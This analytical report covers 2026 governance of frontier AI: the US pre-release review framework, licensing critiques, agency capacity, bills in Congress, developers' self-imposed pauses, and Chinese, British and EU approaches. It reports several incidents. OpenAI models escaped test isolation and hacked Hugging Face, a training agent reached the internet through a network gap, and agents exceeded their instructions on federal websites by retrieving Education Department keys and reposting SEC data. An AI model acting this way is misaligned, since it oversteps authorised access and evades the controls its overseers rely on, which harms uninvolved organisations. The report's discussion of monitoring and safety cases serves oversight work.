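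Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

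The definition may now be vaguer and broader than the one in the order, which concerned only cyber capabilities. A source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for three or four large developers who speak to officials every week, but a smaller company without such contacts can't tell whether its next model is covered.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd for a security review, since nobody can recall published weights. One argument for the exclusion is that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so restrictions on American open models might send users to Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. But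 this is an argument against restricting release, and officials could still test an American open model beforehand and warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

The framework also does not set up public reporting of incidents, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found. The omission drew attention because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents with its own models.

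The benchmark is classified, and officials have some reason to keep it secret. If they published it, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which abilities worried the NSA. The order doesn't classify the framework, though, and rules on whom to contact or how long a review lasts would reveal little to a hostile state. An official defended keeping the framework unpublished by telling Axios that unclassified information needn't be something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone, which isn't really a security reason.

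Chris McGuire, who had sympathized with the officials behind the June export order, called this decision "baffling". *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported concern that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy favours the biggest developers, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

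The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In August, officials had not said whether an allied government could be a trusted partner. The answer affects Britain in particular because it has its own institute for testing frontier models.

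### Is it a licensing system?

Critics on both sides of American politics say that the government now licenses frontier AI in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Adam Conner makes the fullest case from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps together let officials set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. He writes that every request after the export controls on Anthropic carried an implicit threat.

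Conner also worries about abuse. Without published rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which the President's family had invested go ahead. These examples are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that either has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

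The administration can answer that the framework is not a licensing system, because no law or order requires developers to get permission. Companies themselves asked for early contact with the government, and they have good reasons to want it, such as getting defensive tools to hospitals and banks sooner. According to Axios's source, OpenAI began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. The framework does not cover developers of open models or less advanced ones.

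Both sides rely heavily on the Anthropic case, but it is weaker evidence about the review than it seems. Anthropic was not resisting a review, and its model was already on sale when officials acted. The case shows that the government can take a model off the market, but not that a company must submit a model for review before releasing it. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for the critics because its developer changed the launch date and customers when officials asked, though this is only one case and the delay lasted thirteen days.

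Pressure on Meta supports the same conclusion. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google had done. A clearer test would come if a leading developer refused review outright and released a covered model anyway.

On the available evidence, the critics are right about closed models from the largest companies, for which a request to wait has worked much like a temporary veto. But "licensing" is a slightly misleading word, because a proper licensing system has published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Judge Patel struck down the encryption rules partly because they set no deadline. Companies have less legal recourse under the voluntary system than they would under licensing, because a developer that agrees to delay a model has no refusal to take to court, and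 the order expressly gives companies no enforceable rights against the government.

### Whether the agencies can do the job

The agencies have little money for this work. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants it to grow. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. These estimates come from supporters of such a centre, but even the lowest is more than four times CAISI's current budget.

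The order adds tasks but no funding. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget. The order also directs the government to expand cyber hiring through the Tech Force, a recruitment scheme. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the scheme had hired ten people since its launch in December.

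Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute counted six model releases in one recent three-month period. At that rate, the agencies would be testing about six models at any time under a 90-day review, and about two under a 30-day review. The shorter review that Sacks won for the companies therefore also made the agencies' workload more manageable, though it gave them a third of the time to examine each model.

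Expertise is less scarce at the NSA, because finding and exploiting software flaws is part of its ordinary work. Its benchmark is probably the strongest part of the system. But the agency also has an interest in using the models itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". If the NSA learned from an early model how to break into a foreign network, it might prefer that the flaw stay unrepaired. The order directs agencies to coordinate the repair of flaws, but an outsider could not check whether the NSA had reported everything it found.

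CAISI might have provided some of that outside scrutiny by publishing its evaluations, but in June news reports said it had been told to stop. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the science adviser about those reports and urged them to let the research be published where possible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Unpublished tests can still help the government, but everyone else has to trust that they were done competently.

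Officials depend on the companies throughout the process. In June and July, engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI went to Washington to help officials understand the models they were judging. This makes sense because nobody else knows the models as well, but testers with few staff of their own will find it hard to challenge what a developer's engineers tell them. An agency that stores details of every leading model is also an attractive target for foreign spies.

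### The companies' hand in the rules

The companies shaped the order and the framework at nearly every stage. Sacks conveyed the industry's fears to Trump, which stopped the May version. The White House briefed leading developers before the June signing and invited their chief executives to attend. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) took this as a sign that the administration considered early industry support central to success. Three developers then marked up the draft framework. In the week of the signing, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, which would strengthen CAISI and replace state AI laws with a national standard (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

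Any voluntary scheme gives companies some of this influence, because it can't work unless they accept it. The choice of companies is harder to defend. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and its chief executive champions open models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Hospitals and small developers had no comparable chance to argue their case, though the timing of his meeting does not prove that he won the exemption for open models.

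Companies have influenced the rules without gaining control over individual decisions. OpenAI helped to shape the system and still had to accept a release that it didn't want. Anthropic commented on the framework weeks after losing two models for most of June. A broad, unwritten standard suits the largest developers while officials are friendly, but it also gives unfriendly officials room to decide against them.

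### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a law, and their proposals differ in how much power they would give the government. Obernolte's bill is the most modest. It would establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder for an administration to close or sideline CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* supports a similar measure, the AI Security and Innovation Act, partly because White House factions have competed for control of model reviews.

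Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would set rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models and override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

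The Hugging Face incident prompted House members to unveil a tougher proposal on 23 July, a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, appeared the same month, and Restrepo (2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) thought it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Conner regards both as early attempts at what is needed. He would let a President restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, the company could go to court, and Congress could perhaps overrule it.

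Congress had not moved beyond proposals by October. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for a law with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her committee oversees the Commerce Department, so such a law could give civilian testers a more secure role than Executive Order 14409, which let the NSA director set the threshold.

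## Who decided on training, internal use and pauses in 2026

The American review framework takes effect when a developer is about to give a model to outsiders. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often used it on its own code. As far as outsiders can tell, companies still made all these earlier decisions themselves in 2026, and OpenAI several times decided to stop. It cited safety rather than national security, but one of its main worries was a model that could break into computer systems, an ability the NSA's benchmark also measures.

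OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs without live access to the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI runs all of these controls itself and tightened them after a series of failures that summer.

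### The pauses of July and August

In July OpenAI disclosed that it had let some staff use an unreleased model built for long tasks and then withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. The company wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and restored limited access.

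The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was more serious. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards removed. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which to resume.

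On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on its own tests, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold.

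Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal safety policy, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The August post is signed only "OpenAI", so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers and the executives agreed.

OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, and the company judges what is sufficient. This is looser than the commitment Fortune (2026) reported, which was to pause once a model reached the critical level.

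The government learned of at least part of this. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government that Astra would come out later than planned, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The official did not say when OpenAI told the government, and mentioned only the release, although OpenAI was also cutting back training and internal use. The disclosure does seem to have been voluntary, since nothing in Executive Order 14409 obliges a developer to report a pause. The administration was near the bottom of the scale from being informed to owning the project, because it knew what OpenAI had chosen to tell it and had no clear right to more.

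### The September halt

OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks after that announcement. Fortune (2026) noted that it was the first model the company had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk under its own policy.

On 20 September an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until 1 October. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

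The public learned of the pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that OpenAI warned the agencies involved, but it does not mention any notice to the government about the pause.

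President Trump opposed slowing down. That week he agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but he later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI kept its training stopped for several more days anyway.

### What outsiders could see

The most thorough outside study of a developer's internal work was by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

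Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the figure is. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it aimed to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than silent editing, and Anthropic's reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check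 METR's conclusion.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

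The difference matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, speeding up research too much has consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff used the model.

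The August risk report revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic called "Model 2". Staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" to write code, run agents and generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said that it had no plans to release Model 2 and that it routinely trained exploratory models it never meant to sell. OpenAI also chose what to disclose. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reported that in September the company described six more incidents of worrying behaviour by its models and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally.

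Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters more about unreleased models than the companies have published. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They described internal models that were far more capable than any on sale and difficult, sometimes impossible, to control even in testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) lists the options that employees were debating: keep future models for internal use only, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources were anonymous and the companies have not published the test results, so it is hard to judge how severe the problem is.

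### Why reviewing releases leaves a gap

An agency that reviews releases doesn't necessarily govern training or internal use. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is designed for models that developers plan to share with outsiders. Anthropic had no plans to share Model 2, so its review might never begin.

If Anthropic or OpenAI decided that its strongest models were too dangerous to release and kept them for its own researchers, the federal review could miss those models. The company would look cautious, but its staff could still use them to build the next ones.

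Some information reaches governments by other routes. The early access that Anthropic promised officials in June may or may not cover an exploratory model like Model 2. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. That office is not part of the national security establishment under either definition, and the summaries have the same weakness as Anthropic's public report, because the developer writes them.

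Earlier testing alone would not close the gap. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests of the long-running model it withdrew in July missed failures that appeared only when staff used it. A government tester with a month and similar tests would probably have missed them too. To follow what happens inside a company, officials would need to know when a large training run begins, hear promptly about incidents, and see the monitoring records. They would also need the power to stop a run if they were to control what happens there.

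### Should developers keep these decisions?

The best case for leaving these decisions to developers rests on their speed and expertise. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. No agency in Washington could review the evidence that quickly, and few officials would understand it as well as the people running the experiment.

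Companies have also been willing to make sacrifices for caution. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, and it accepted delays to its research. It stopped training in September while the President was dismissing the idea of a slowdown. If the White House had made the decision, the pause might have been shorter or never happened. Officials who could halt training might also use that power against a company they disliked, as some critics suspected in June.

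But companies can change the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. In its revised policy, it argued that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards went ahead. In June it called for a global pause. In August it said its own most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These positions are consistent, since a company can want everyone to pause but refuse to pause alone. They also mean that each developer's decision depends on rivals it does not control.

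The damage also extends beyond the company. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and neither did the federal agencies whose websites the agents searched. In September, OpenAI's safety case rested on a false assumption that was discovered only because of a breach.

The case for letting developers decide is much stronger for stopping training than for restarting it. Stopping is urgent and mainly hurts the company itself, while restarting can usually wait a few days and exposes other people to the risk. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident", and it alone decided when that was. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the halt ended, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A government could ask to see that documentation before a run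 resumes without taking over the decision to stop. However, officials might be slow or favour one company, and a developer waiting for them could lose ground to competitors, including Chinese ones.

### Limits agreed among laboratories

To address the problem of competition, OpenAI proposes that developers agree on common limits. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety grew, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*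 (2026) notes that OpenAI wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but left open the exact threshold and how to pass it.

Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to tell when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. The measure takes little computing power to calculate. OpenAI said it would publish how its own scores had changed over time.

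Perplexity would be a weak limit by itself, so much would depend on the other tests. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The limit might also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had paused in the summer because of safety concerns.

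Under OpenAI's plan, developers would set the limits and governments would make those limits easier to keep. OpenAI has said it will build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". Elsewhere it has asked governments to shift companies' incentives, help with monitoring and coordination, and encourage international cooperation.

A voluntary agreement could start sooner than a law, and companies that helped to write it might respect it more. But each developer would need to trust the others' measurements, and Anthropic's redactions show how reluctant companies are to share such evidence with competitors. A government body could check the measurements in confidence, impose penalties and, at least within its own territory, regulate developers that never signed. Even a private agreement might need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold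 back their products can face antitrust challenges.

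## China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Governments outside the United States divide these decisions differently. China's Communist Party treats nearly every field as a matter of national security, but mostly leaves oversight of AI companies to the country's internet regulator and economic ministries. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department and cannot give companies orders. The European Union (EU) leaves national security to its member states and regulates the most capable models as products.

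### China's published doctrine

In November 2013 the Chinese Communist Party decided to create a Central National Security Commission, and Xi Jinping became its chairman. At the commission's first meeting, in April 2014, he announced a "holistic national security concept" that covered eleven fields, including politics, the armed forces, the economy, culture, technology and natural resources. He said its purpose was the people's security and its foundation was political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power. Later official lists cover about twenty fields, including AI and data.

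Ullman later regretted defining security so broadly, but Xi had an organizational reason to do so. He wanted a single commission to coordinate security work across the whole government. Unlike the American National Security Council, the commission is a Party organ that sets policy for both the ministries and the army. It publishes very little. At a meeting in May 2023 it called for better "security governance" of data and AI, but the official account did not mention any company or model.

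China's National Security Law of July 2015 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to the state's political power, sovereignty, unity and territory, the people's welfare, sustainable development and "other major national interests". It calls for core information technology to be "secure and controllable" and provides for security reviews of foreign investment and key technologies. Citizens and organizations must give security and military bodies "necessary support and assistance". A Chinese company that refused the army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, would therefore have a much weaker legal position. But the duty to assist does not specify who decides what a company trains or when it releases a model.

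The doctrine's other main element is military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology, people and contracts between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission for it in 2017. American officials often describe it as a system that gives the army whatever civilian firms invent. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2021 that this description treats a goal as something China had already achieved.

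In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 Chinese military contract notices related to AI. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes still led, but many of the winners were younger firms that reported no state ownership. The army was buying from these firms much as the Pentagon buys from American ones. A senior US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. If true, this is evidence of cooperation, but not that the army directs DeepSeek's research.

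### Registration, and what it leaves out

The clearest case of a state taking a decision from companies came in August 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies brought in rules for generative AI. Until then, companies had decided for themselves when to launch chatbots. Now they must assess the security of any service capable of influencing opinion, and register it, before offering it to the Chinese public. The administration is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, so it is closer to the political leadership than an ordinary regulator is.

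China's tests mostly cover the content a model produces. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that the standard classifies as ones to refuse. Registration therefore lets officials block a model's public release on grounds of political security. This is a firmer power than American officials have under Executive Order 14409, which addresses a different danger.

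China's registration requirement has not kept many products off the market. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Bloomberg Intelligence now counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and use it on the company's own code without registering it, which leaves much the same gap as in the American system.

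### Open weights and the export list of October 2026

China's leading developers give away models that American officials would probably want to examine before release. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay on AI governance, describes three models whose full weights private companies published in 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. One benchmark does not fully measure hacking ability. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas the US government took Mythos 5 offline in June over its hacking abilities.

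Chinese officials may have approved these releases, or nobody may have asked them. Publishing weights brings China foreign users and influence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that developers also argue that security teams can inspect an open model and adapt it for defence. Either way, the companies kept to their business strategy under a doctrine that could easily have justified stopping it.

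In October the government gave itself a way to intervene. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Until the new list takes effect, exporters of these technologies must register each transfer beforehand, including transfers already under way. In answers to reporters carried by ifeng (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained how the controls would work:

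- Officials would ban the export of some technologies outright, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences for others, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.
- Open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on filing. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.
- Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export. Installing it on the company's own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.
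- Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting the model's technology.

The last rule is the opposite of the US Commerce Department's position in its June order against Anthropic. China's version fits the ordinary idea of an export better, but it does less to stop a foreign user from asking a hosted model for help with an attack. The spokesperson did not explain how officials would treat an open model that can itself write malicious code, a question that could matter more than the rest of the list.

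The ministry said the AI controls were needed partly because of the danger of attacks on infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and partly to keep AI under human control. It said it had consulted the main companies first. Like the American Commerce Department, it is an economic ministry using a security power.

Later press reports show how easily registration can be mistaken for approval. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two developers had won "state approval", citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026), cited the same account but reported only that the firms had completed registration, then released their models and licensed them abroad. The announcement itself calls only for registration. On paper,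 officials had a right to be informed and would gain a veto over restricted technologies once the list took effect. In practice, a company that valued its relations with Beijing might treat registration as a request for permission.

### Control over people and ownership

Chinese officials appear to control who works on AI and who owns AI companies more tightly than they control individual models. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. On 28 September it reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese outlet relaying the story, stresses that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to all the families concerned. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) points out that China had long restricted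 travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms. China was now extending the practice to private companies.

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the published law supports only part of their account. Under State Council rules in force since 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Xinhua, the state news agency, gave the rules' purpose as protecting "sovereignty, security and development interests" in a summary by 孙 and 李 (2026), *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行*. That provision does not obviously cover an engineer who has broken no rule, or her husband. If the reports are accurate, officials are relying on some other power or on the companies' compliance.

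The government also overruled the owners of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, after they sold it to Meta for about $2 billion. InternetUA (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

The Chinese state owns small parts of the industry. It has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (Caixin, 2026), and state-backed investors have held 1% stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. But the state did not build the leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot raised money from private technology groups. Officials who took over such a company would risk losing the people who made it valuable, which may be why they monitor whether those people leave the country.

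### A promised law and an essay on human survival

China still has no single AI law. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reports that it would also set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This could matter a great deal because it would include training and internal use, which the registration rules barely cover. Wang gave no date and did not say which body would enforce the standards. The State Council put an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but then dropped it, so the announcement is weak evidence that one is close.

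Two weeks later the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", Qing writes, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

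Thorbecke mentions an official safety framework that, like the essay, warns of AI accelerating its own development. These warnings look like attempts at securitization, but no exceptional measures have followed. Qing wants early warning systems, emergency plans and firm red lines, along with room for industry to experiment, and does not call for a slowdown. Zhipu says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and no Chinese regulator has publicly objected.

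Qing also asks countries to oppose stretching the meaning of "national security" in AI, and criticizes unnamed states for repeatedly imposing export controls. Exactly a month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed security controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry can fairly answer that its draft leaves most technology free to export, but the complaint is still awkward for a government whose official doctrine lists AI as a field of national security.

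### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the new remit also left out bias in AI systems.

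The institute still belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its change of name brought closer ties to the security agencies. It works with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and runs a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. This arrangement makes sense because testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent need advice from people who know how to make one, and much of that knowledge is secret.

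The institute, which is not a regulator, depends on developers for access to models before release and cannot delay a release. In 2025 Google told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public. Parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made at an AI summit, but it had broken no law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government later postponed the bill.

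The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise and money. Its budget of about £66 million a year is several times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, and developers value its findings because they get skilled testing for free. Its early access to American models also depends partly on whether the US government accepts allied governments as trusted partners.

British ministers can block or unwind deals in AI, one of 17 sensitive sectors, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In 2022 they used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They can prevent a foreign takeover of an AI company, but have no comparable power over what the company releases. They must also worry about driving investment away. Zhou notes that OpenAI paused a large data centre project in north-east England in April 2026, mainly because of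 electricity prices.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law of the three, but it excludes national security almost entirely. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that anyone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army, a spy agency or a private contractor. The exemption exists because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments did not want the EU to gain influence over it through a product safety law.

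The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The act does not apply to a system that a French intelligence agency uses only to sort intercepted messages, but it does apply if the police later use the same system to investigate burglaries. Civil liberties groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, warned that governments could escape the act's safeguards by declaring that a surveillance tool served national security. This is a weakness because the government that wants the tool also makes the first judgement about its purpose. Courts can still review that judgement, as European judges did when Bulgaria tried to treat drug trafficking as a security matter.

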